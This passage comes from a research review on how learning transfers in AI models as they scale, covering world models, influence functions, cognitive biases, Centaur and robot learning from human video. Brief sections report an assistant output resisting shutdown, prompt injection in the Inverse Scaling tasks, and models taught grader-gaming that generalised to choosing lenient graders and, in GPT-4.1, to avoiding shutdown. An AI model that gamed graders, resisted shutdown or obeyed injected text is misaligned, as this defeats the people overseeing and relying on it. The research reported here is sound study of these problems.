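3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. If the model uses the right facts, two situations that are alike in those facts should get similar predictions.

The orbit model did badly. It often made similar predictions for very different situations, and different predictions for similar ones.

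Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple nearest-neighbour method, given the true masses and positions, did recover Newton's law from every sample.

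The comparison isn't quite fair to the transformer, which was given only the orbits. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. The team partly addressed this by training another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and giving it some true outputs from each test sequence, but that model still did badly. The strange formulas are weaker evidence, because the search program has to return some formula whatever the predictions are. They show that Newton's law is missing, but not that the network calculates with sines and cosines of the masses.

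The team found a clearer rule of thumb in models trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Nearly all the moves these models predicted were legal. When the team fine-tuned one model to draw the board, the model often put pieces in the wrong places, but these wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. The model had kept enough information to choose a legal move, which was all its training required.

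This incomplete knowledge still helped with new tasks. The table shows a transformer's accuracy on three new questions, with and without earlier training on Othello moves.

| Question about the board | Trained from scratch | Trained first on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more pieces? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more pieces in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
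| Does black have more pieces along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Four other network designs also gained on all three questions. Transfer can therefore be large when the model has learned only part of the underlying structure. Designs that did better on the probe also tended to do better on these questions, although five designs is a small sample for a correlation.

Vafa and colleagues compared model designs, not sizes, so their results can't show whether a larger orbit model would learn Newton's law. They also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The numbers were not labelled as forces. Although the models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, they did not apply it to these numbers, and most of their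 predictions were poor.

### Tracing answers to training text

The best evidence that size does lead to more general learning comes from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated which passages in the training data had most affected a given output. An influence function approximates how much an output would change if a passage z counted for slightly more in training:

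influence of z = −(slope of f) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on z)

Here f measures how likely the model is to give the output, and the slopes describe how f and the loss on z change as the model's weights change. H measures how strongly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place. For example, a model might have one weight, and raising it might increase f at a rate of 2 and change the loss on z at a rate of −3. If H is 6, the influence is −2 × 1/6 × (−3) = 1, so more training on z makes the output more likely. If H is 60, the influence is 0.1. For a real model, H is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it.

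They applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The table shows passages that strongly influenced the same outputs in a small model and a large one.

| Output | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant says that it does not want to be shut down | Unrelated passages with words such as "continue" and "existing" | A novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, wants the crew to stay |
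| The solution to a word problem about selling clips | A legal document about clips in an elevator accident | A worked calculation about how many friends people have |
| Python code that searches a sorted list | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | Java code that does the same search |
| A joke biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | A passage about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | A satirical article about British politics |

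The small model's passages mostly share words with the output, while the large model's share a theme or a method. The Java example suggests that training on one programming language contributes to answers in another. Grosse and colleagues chose some of these passages as illustrations, but the passages ranked above them for the large model were also relevant. The researchers report the same trend towards abstraction across human languages. For simple facts, such as the usual measure of inflation, both models drew on passages that contained the answer.

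The large models still depended on surface form. A passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the team reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. The order should not matter so much to a system that has stored the fact itself.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for the effect of retraining the network with an extra passage. They also searched only a fraction of the training text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such methods performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights may not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Random error is unlikely to turn up a novel about Hal for a question about shutdown, so the contrast between the two models is probably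 real. But this contrast doesn't establish that the large model would have answered differently without the novel.

### Features shared between languages

Looking inside a model gives a more direct test. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces parts of a network with more interpretable components trained to imitate the originals. Researchers can then trace which features activate which others as the model produces an answer.

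Anthropic used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in different languages. In each language, the same core features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness, which other parts of the model then turned into a word in that language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model.

Shared features could explain why adding languages was less of a burden for larger models in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, since a model doesn't have to relearn the concept of "opposite" for each language. However, Anthropic's comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size. The shared features also may not be neutral between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree. Some found that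 models process other languages through representations biased towards English, while others found grammatical features that several languages share.

If a model represents a question the same way in English, French and Chinese, a bad rule it learned from English text can also affect its answers in French and Chinese.

### Larger models and planted shortcuts

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts, meaning features that go with a label by accident. They planted these shortcuts in prompts that contained a few labelled examples and a new case to label. If every positive film review in a prompt contains the word "popcorn", a model can adopt the bad rule of looking for "popcorn" and ignore the reviewer's opinion when it labels the next review.

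A plausible explanation is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt. This would make them better at learning a new task from good examples, but worse when the examples contain an accidental pattern. A small model that barely uses the examples is hard to mislead with them.

This kind of shortcut differs from the arithmetic rules because the model picks it up from the prompt and its weights don't change. It also isn't always an error. If the examples are the only description of the task, the user might want to sort reviews by whether they mention popcorn.

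### Accuracy that falls and then rises

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Some of the winning tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the question is "Which of these is not a bird, a sparrow or a trout?" A model that matches "bird" with "sparrow" will get it wrong, while a model that guesses will be right half the time. The invented figures below show what happens if models, as they get larger, first learn to match words and then to handle "not".

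| Model | Guesses | Matches words | Handles "not" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Large | 5% | 15% | 80% | 82.5% |

The medium model scores worse than the small one because it has learned a rule of thumb that the small one hasn't, and the rule fails on this question. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would expect the large model to do even worse.

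*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of 11 Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, accuracy fell as models grew, then rose once they were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks still showed a steady decline. When the researchers also had the models reason step by step, accuracy on many of the U-shaped tasks rose steadily with model size. So the larger models could often follow the better procedure, but whether they did depended on small changes to the prompt.

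*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the prize, identifies two kinds of task that seem to fit the U shape: those that contain an easier task and those with misleading examples in the prompt. The misleading examples resemble the planted shortcuts of Tang and colleagues, so their finding might also reverse in larger models, though the tasks differ.

The paper predicted that prompt injection would keep getting worse. In this kind of attack, the text that a model is supposed to process contains an instruction, such as a sentence to be copied that ends with an order to write something else. Performance on the prize's version of this task first improved with model size and then declined. Following instructions is one of a language model's most general abilities, but here the model follows an instruction that it should have treated as ordinary text. A general procedure can therefore also cause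 negative transfer if the model applies it in the wrong place.

### When gaming a grader spreads

Models deliberately taught a bad strategy can also apply it in new situations. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned four models on more than a thousand examples of gaming a grader. The tasks were harmless, such as writing a poem or a short program, and the sample answers met the grading rule literally without doing the task well. The models then gamed graders in new situations, for example by choosing a less knowledgeable grader when they could. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated bad behaviour, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

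A model that had learned only the particular tricks in those examples would have been unlikely to pick a lenient grader. It seems to have learned a broader, harmful strategy, closer to "do whatever scores well". The four models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, so only the Qwen pair can be compared by parameter count, and two sizes can't establish a trend.

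### Size strengthens both

On this evidence, larger models seem to get better at detecting and using regularities of every kind, including accidental ones, rather than simply replacing rules of thumb with general procedures. The larger Llama was better at multiplication but still relied on a collection of rules, and the large models that linked Python to Java were still sensitive to word order.

If that is right, reading (a), that transfer grows with model size, should hold where the regularities in the source also give correct answers in the target. Where they give wrong answers, a larger model may show more negative transfer, at least until it is large enough to learn when a rule does not apply. The U-shaped tasks suggest that this can happen, but they provide no general way to predict at what size it will.

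The studies of models' inner workings also don't support reading (b), that someone could forecast transfer from smaller models. Each of their size comparisons includes only two sizes, which is too few to distinguish a smooth curve from a sudden jump.

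## Whether human biases of judgement pass to models, and whether size removes them

Psychologists have spent fifty years cataloguing cognitive biases, the errors that human rules of thumb produce. If a model makes the same errors, it may have learned the rules behind them from people. Biases also provide a new way to test the effect of size, because a larger model could copy human judgement more closely, including its mistakes, or get better at finding the right answer.

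### Two biases and how to score them

Anchoring is the tendency to base an estimate on whatever number comes up first, even an irrelevant one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. In the control version, the model states what level of resources it would allocate to some purpose. In the treatment version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. That figure carries no information about the right level, so a consistent difference between the allocations in the two versions is a bias.

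Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, calculates the score for items like this as

bias score = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected from the human bias. Suppose there are eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. If a model's average answer is option 5.0 without the anchor and option 6.6 with it, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16, which means the anchor raised the average allocation by 16 percentage points.

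Framing is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are reworded. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, illustrate it with two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other an 83% success rate. The first is the better choice, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but "success" sounds better than "mortality".

Knipper and colleagues score such items without a control version, by counting the share of answers that show the bias. This makes their scores harder to interpret, because a model that picked a surgeon at random would look biased half the time. On the paired anchoring item, random answers would average a score of about zero.

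### Intuitive errors in the early GPT models

An early study found that human-like errors became more common as model size increased. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave OpenAI's models semantic illusions and cognitive reflection tests, two kinds of question with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous cognitive reflection question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

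As the GPT models grew larger and more fluent, they gave more answers that were intuitive but wrong. The later ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. They often reasoned step by step, but they stayed accurate even when Hagendorff and colleagues prevented them from doing so.

The rise and fall resembles the U-shaped curves of the Inverse Scaling Prize, where performance got worse and then better as models grew. But size is a doubtful explanation for the fall, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters preferred, so it differed from the earlier models in much more than size. The rise may only show that the smallest models did not understand the questions well enough to be misled by them.

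### Forty-five models and eight biases

In a much larger test, Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios covering eight biases. They filled in each scenario with 25 combinations of specifics and numbers, and presented every version at five levels of detail. They collected almost 2.9 million answers from 45 models, some of which they tested at several settings of randomness. The most biased model gave biased answers 57.3% of the time, and the least biased 17.8%.

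They state in their abstract that size above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but in their conclusion that it can do so "by up to 39.5%". They never define a case. The figure is probably a difference between two models, because 57.3 minus 17.8 is 39.5. If so, it is in percentage points, and it doesn't imply that size failed to help in the other 60.5% of cases. The difference also can't be attributed to size alone, because the least biased model was o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering and whose size it has not published.

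The Qwen2.5 family gives a better comparison because it has seven sizes. The table shows the percentage of biased answers, calculated from the published scores. Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

| Parameters | All eight biases | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.3 | 43.7 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4 | 44.1 | 86.8 | 52.8 |
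| 3 billion | 40.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 42.0 | 64.2 | 53.0 |
| 14 billion | 33.7 | 29.7 | 63.5 | 60.9 |
| 32 billion | 30.6 | 27.7 | 39.8 | 59.9 |
| 72 billion | 30.6 | 23.9 | 44.2 | 59.5 |

The average over all eight biases falls fairly steadily and then levels off. Framing hardly changes between 3 and 14 billion parameters, then drops by 24 points to 40% at 32 billion, where extrapolation from the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models would have given about 63%. Representativeness doesn't improve. In the same seven models, then, the average looks like a smooth law, framing looks like a threshold, and representativeness fits neither pattern. With one model at each size, some of the steps could be chance.

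Across all 45 models, size only weakly predicted bias. It explained 20% of the variation in scores for interpretation bias (reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous situation), 12% for framing, 2% for anchoring and less than 1% for representativeness. Whether a model had been built to reason explained 21.5% of the variation in framing scores, more than size did. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developer of Qwen2.5, gave biased answers to 18% of the framing questions, less than half the rate of either of the two largest Qwen2.5 models.

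Knipper and colleagues also conclude that the benefit of size shrinks above 32 billion parameters. The evidence is thin, because Qwen2.5 is the only family in which they tested both a 32-billion-parameter model and a larger one. In the Llama family, biased answers fell from 39% at 8 billion parameters to 27% at 70 billion, but without a model in between, we can't tell where in that range the improvement came.

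Some of the improvement may also have little to do with human heuristics. Choosing between the surgeons requires subtracting 11 from 100, which very small models may not manage. And some "biased" answers are defensible. In one example, a model is told that one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and has to say which is the therapist when one wears overalls and the other dress trousers. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the one in dress trousers as a bias because they treat both people as equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of occupation, and a better-informed model might rely on them more. This could be part of the reason why size didn't help with representativeness.

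### Pre-training sets the pattern

If models get their biases from people, they could get them in pre-training or in fine-tuning. To separate the two, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They used three random seeds for each combination and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

Itzhak and colleagues chose T5 and OLMo because fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One was a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Both models scored close to zero on this measure before fine-tuning. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of T5 still scored above zero and most versions of OLMo still scored below it.

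The full set of biases showed the same tendency. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as coordinates and measured how well the models formed groups, using a silhouette score that runs from −1 to 1. Grouping the models by pre-training gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Pre-training therefore mattered more than instruction data, but even the pre-training groups overlapped heavily.

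T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, so the effect attributed to pre-training in this comparison may partly come from those differences. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Both base models have 7 billion parameters, and the biases of the fine-tuned versions again grouped mainly by base model.

The near-zero scores before fine-tuning make it less clear that biases originate in pre-training. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pre-training leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. The belief-bias result could equally well be described as fine-tuning producing the bias and the base model determining its direction. Either way, a developer could not have predicted that direction from the model's size and fine-tuning data alone. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training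 had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma.

### Longer reasoning

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If reasoning models work similarly, they should become less biased the longer they reason. Kraishan tested this with 30 business scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. He used seven models from four families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and requested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

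The limits did not reliably control how long the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned for longer as the limit rose, but only up to an average of 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. In all four model families, the reasoning models had slightly larger biases than the versions without reasoning, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. Telling models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered that score by 0.015, about a tenth, but this could be due to chance because there were only five anchoring items.

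Framing scored −0.336, meaning that the wording changed the models' answers in the opposite direction to people's. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, averaged −0.586, although the five items varied widely. Kraishan notes that someone who chose the option with the highest average payoff would produce the same reversal on the loss-aversion items. This undermines his measure of overall bias, which ignores the sign and would count those choices as a large bias. His anchoring results don't have this problem.

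Kraishan's results seem to conflict with those of Knipper and colleagues, who found that reasoning models resisted framing better. Both can be right, because Knipper and colleagues count only errors in the same direction as the human bias. A model that overcorrects would look unbiased in their test but strongly biased in Kraishan's.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that a warning in the prompt reduces some biases but not others. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are older than most of Kraishan's models. On opinion questions, all three chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Prompts that discouraged the bias made answers depend much less on the order of the options, but slightly worsened performance on judgement questions, such as those testing anchoring. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference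 for the first option to how developers train models, so even a strong and consistent bias need not be a human heuristic.

They also looked for biases inside Llama and Qwen. A simple classifier identified with 97.8% accuracy, from a model's internal activity, whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged a heuristic. This shows that the instruction affects the activity, but not that the classifier had found the heuristic itself. In a stronger test, they altered the activity and reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, though for judgement biases this lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points.

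### The human rule or text about the experiment

A model can give the typical human answer because it uses the human rule or because it has read about the experiment. Classic experiments appear in many textbooks and articles, usually with both the common mistake and the correct answer. Recall can therefore make a model look more biased than it is, or less. Changing the test can help to separate the two explanations:

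| Change to the test | If the model uses the human rule | If the model repeats text about the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| New story and numbers, same trap | The error remains | The error becomes less likely |
| Familiar wording, but the rule now gives the right answer | The answer is right | The model may give the old answer, now wrong |
| Several different anchors | Estimates follow the anchor | Estimates do not follow the anchor consistently |
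| Trap removed | The error disappears | The error may remain |

In Tversky and Kahneman's word-frequency test, for example, a researcher could replace r with a letter that is more common at the start of words than in the third position. Someone who uses the availability rule would then be right, while a model that had memorised the original answer might wrongly choose the third position.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the original and a modified version of the word-frequency test in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models showed signs of the availability heuristic, but its strength varied by model and language. On the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, the models beat the human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. The puzzle is well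 known, so the models may have recalled the correct answer.

Anchoring is the best candidate for a rule that models really use. Kraishan found it in all seven models, in scenarios not copied from a classic experiment. However, the process behind it may differ from the one in people. Numbers that appear close together in ordinary text are often similar, so a model trained to predict text could learn to favour numbers close in value to the one it has just read. This would produce anchoring even if no person had ever shown the bias.

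Many of language models' wrong answers don't resemble human errors. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) separated answers that contained a known human mistake from those that were wrong in some other way. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of its answers. When the study also counted correct answers with sound reasoning as human-like, GPT-4 scored highest at 73.3% and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowest at 8.3%. Counting only errors would have missed this difference, since a weak model can make many mistakes without having learned any human heuristic.

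### Centaur

The studies so far test models that learned about people indirectly, mostly from text. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on human choices. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text in a dataset called Psych-101. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this dataset to predict each participant's next choice, adding 0.15% more parameters. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

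Because Centaur and the original Llama are almost the same size, the difference in their losses measures transfer from the human data. The table gives the loss for each model, including cognitive models psychologists designed for particular experiments. Guessing at random between a participant's two options gives a loss of 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
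| New participants in experiments from the training data | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new cover story tests whether Centaur had memorised an experiment. In the training data, participants chose spaceships that flew to planets in search of treasure. The test used the same task with magic carpets instead. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than Llama did, so what it had learned was not specific to the spaceship story. Llama did only a little better than guessing, which suggests that training on text had taught it little about how people learn in this task.

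The other two tests are less convincing. In the three-option test, participants chose repeatedly between sources of reward. Psych-101 had no such experiment with exactly three options, but it had some with two and some with more than three. The logical reasoning test came from a domain that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out, and it used questions based on the US law school admission test. Those questions normally have five options, and giving each an equal probability produces a loss of 1.61. Fine-tuning helped, but if the experiment kept the five-option format, Centaur's predictions were still no better than guessing.

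Predicting the next choice is also easier when the model can see what the same person did before. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play through three experiments using its own earlier choices instead, and its behaviour resembled that of human participants. In one experiment, it had to predict the choices of either people or an artificial agent. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent, and human participants showed the same pattern.

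There is little evidence on model size. In six further experiments, on topics such as moral decisions and economic games, Centaur captured human behaviour consistently, while smaller models and models without fine-tuning did not. This supports reading (a), that transfer grows with model size, but it doesn't test whether the smaller models' results could have predicted Centaur's.

Critics mainly object to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mental process that produces it, and that the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that matching people's choices is evidence that a model thinks as they do, and calls for closer scrutiny of the training data.

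These objections do not undermine the results on new cover stories, since transfer does not require a human mechanism. But they limit what Centaur can show about heuristics, because two different rules can lead to the same choices in 160 experiments and to different ones in the next. To find out whether Centaur uses a particular human rule, researchers would need an experiment in which that rule leads to different choices than the alternatives do.

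## Human demonstrations in robot learning: model size or variety of data

The dataset behind Centaur records which option people chose, whereas robot researchers record how people move and train a robot to copy those movements. A recording of someone clearing a table contains many small rules of thumb, such as where to grip a cup and what to throw away, without anyone having to write them down.

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, which requires a trained operator to steer a robot through the task in a prepared scene. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HumanScale* that all public robot data amounts to about 20,000 hours by the most generous count, while a single collection of human video, HumanNet, holds a million hours. Researchers therefore want robots to learn from video of people using their own hands. They have studied how the amount and variety of data affect this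 learning, but have studied the effect of model size much less.

### From a hand to a training target

A robot can't copy a video directly, because the video contains no motor commands. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, turned video into training targets in four steps:

1. A person did the task repeatedly while wearing a camera on the head and, in some recordings, one on each wrist.
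2. Software worked out from the video how the head moved and where 17 points on the hands were in three dimensions.
3. The team treated the palm, middle finger and ring finger as a stand-in for the robot's gripper, and calculated its position and orientation.
4. They expressed each movement relative to where the hand was when the movement began, as they did for the robot's own movements.

The software has to track the head because the camera moves with it. If someone reaches 12 cm forward while leaning 5 cm forward, the hand gets only 7 cm farther from the camera. Without a correction, the robot would learn to reach 7 cm instead of 12 cm.

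The result is a training example in the same form as a robot demonstration. The model learns to predict the next short stretch of movement from an image and an instruction. A robot controller that works this way and is built on a model of images and text is called a vision-language-action model. The conversion loses some information. Kareer and colleagues couldn't reliably judge from video how far a hand was open, so their robot learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

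A robot with fingers needs more detailed movement data. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 21 points on each human hand and used a robot hand with 22 joints. For each video frame, a program searched for the robot joint angles that best matched the human hand without bending any joint too far. When the team trained on wrist movement alone, the robot did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. Training on fingertip positions gave mixed results, and training on joint angles worked most consistently.

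### Six levels of robot pre-training

Kareer and colleagues worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They chose four tasks in which the human video showed something that the robot data lacked. For each task, they recorded three to five hours of human video and fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of that video and robot data from the most similar task.

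| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put three spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Put away a necklace and a hair clip on a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear nine items from a table ("bussing") | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into two cartons | The rule: white left, brown right | 57% | 78% |

The egg task shows the clearest transfer of a rule. The robot data covered how to put eggs into cartons but not how to sort them, so without the video the robot placed them roughly at random. The other gains are harder to judge because each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials. The 25-point gain on the dresser task, for example, has a standard error of about 10 to 15 points.

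The robot seems to have learned from human video both what to do and how to move. In the spice and dresser tasks, the model first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a bottle, and then carries it out. Training only one of these stages on human video worked less well than training both on it. When only the subtask stage was trained on human video, the robot sometimes reached for bottles already on the tray.

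The team then repeated the comparison with six versions of the model, all the same size. The first had no robot pre-training. The team pre-trained the next four on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and added data from other types of robot for the sixth. They fine-tuned each version with and without human video, so the difference between its two scores measures transfer from people.

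Human video gave no benefit at 0% and 25%, clear gains at 75% and 100%, and larger gains at the sixth level. The benefit increased most at different points for different tasks. On the spice task, it grew sharply between 50% and 75%. On the dresser task, human video didn't help at 50% and may have done harm, and the large increase came after 75%.

Kareer and colleagues compare this to instruction tuning, which helped only the larger FLAN models. But they didn't vary the size of their own model, so the threshold they found is in the training data. It may not depend on variety alone, because a model trained on more combinations of scene and task is normally also trained on more hours of robot data.

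The proposed explanation is that varied pre-training teaches the model to represent human and robot hands in the same way. In plots of the model's internal representations, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters without robot pre-training and overlapped more as pre-training became more varied. This shows that overlap and transfer increased together, but not that one caused the other.

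### Twenty thousand hours of human video

Zheng and colleagues pre-trained a vision-language-action model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours of human video, then fine-tuned each version on teleoperated demonstrations of difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion, a score that gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

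They also measured the model's error in predicting hand movements in human videos that it hadn't seen. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of training video, this error stopped falling or began to rise as training went on, a sign that the model was memorising. With 10,000 or more, it kept falling. The lowest error at each data size fitted the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

with an r² of 0.9983. According to the paper, D is the number of hours of human video. That can't be right, because L is an average of squared errors and can't be negative. The table shows what the formula gives with D in hours and with D in thousands of hours. The last column is a power law that matches the third column at 1,000 and 20,000 hours.

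| Human video | Formula, D in hours | Formula, D in thousands of hours | Power law with the same end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.0033 | 0.0240 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0012 | 0.0219 | 0.0215 |
| 4,000 hours | −0.0009 | 0.0198 | 0.0193 |
| 10,000 hours | −0.0036 | 0.0171 | 0.0167 |
| 20,000 hours | −0.0057 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 1 million hours | −0.0174 | 0.0033 | 0.0081 |
| 10 million hours | −0.0244 | −0.0036 | 0.0057 |

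As printed, the formula gives a negative error from about 3,000 hours onwards, a range that includes three of the five data sizes in the fit. Rounding doesn't explain this, because even the most favourable constants that round to 0.024 and 0.003 give a slightly negative error at 20,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues presumably measured D in thousands of hours. The project page, NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), gives the same r² but omits the formula.

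With D in thousands of hours, the formula works over the measured range, but it must fail at some larger amount of data. Each doubling of the data subtracts about 0.002 from the predicted error, which would reach zero at about 3 million hours. Because of rounding, that point could be anywhere from 0.8 to 18 million hours. HumanNet already has more than 800,000 hours of first-person video, enough to reach the lower end of that range.

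The very high r² does little to show which curve is right. If the five errors had followed the power law in the last column exactly, a straight line against ln(D) would still have fitted them with an r² of about 0.996. The two curves differ by less than 3% between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, but at a million hours the power law predicts an error about two and a half times as large as the straight line does. Zheng and colleagues say they don't extrapolate beyond their data. They also fitted all five points together instead of using the smaller datasets to predict the error for the largest.

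The formula also describes errors on human video, while users care about the robot's performance. Zheng and colleagues report that the error correlates closely with task completion. But both changed steadily as the data grew, and any two quantities that change steadily across five points will be strongly correlated. The completion score also cannot exceed 1. A straight line through the scores of 0.30 and 0.71, plotted against the logarithm of the data, would reach 1 at about 170,000 hours, so the gains per doubling will have to shrink well before the error formula stops holding.

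*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in stereo video, whose paired images contain cues to depth. Its formula is 0.101 − 0.005 × ln(D), which, with D in hours, stays positive until about 590 million hours. This supports the general shape of the EgoScale result, but the formula is based on only four points, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours, and, like EgoScale's, it describes errors on human video.

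### Errors on robots

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors on robots. It held the robot data at about 350 hours and used 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours of human video. Robot data always made up a quarter of the training samples, so adding human video didn't reduce the amount of training on robot data.

They trained two kinds of model. The vision-language-action model was built on Qwen3-VL, a model of images and text with 4 billion parameters. The world-action model, which learns to predict a video of what will happen next as well as the movement, was built on Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. The table compares 1% of the human video with 100%.

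| Measure | Vision-language-action model | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in wrist-translation error, real two-armed robot | 20.2% | 18.8% |
| Fall in wrist-translation error, simulated kitchen | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Task success in the simulated kitchen | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

The error in wrist translation (how far and in which direction the wrist moves) fell in all four comparisons, but a hundred times as much human video reduced it by only a tenth to a fifth. The gains in task success were 13 and 14 extra successes in 240 trials. Each gain has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so either could be due to chance, although both are in the same direction.

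Errors on robots seem to fall more slowly than errors on human video. The next table gives the average percentage fall in error for each tenfold increase in human video, calculated from the published results. For EgoScale, the calculation assumes that D is measured in thousands of hours.

| Study | Range of human video | Error measured on | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Human video | 30% |
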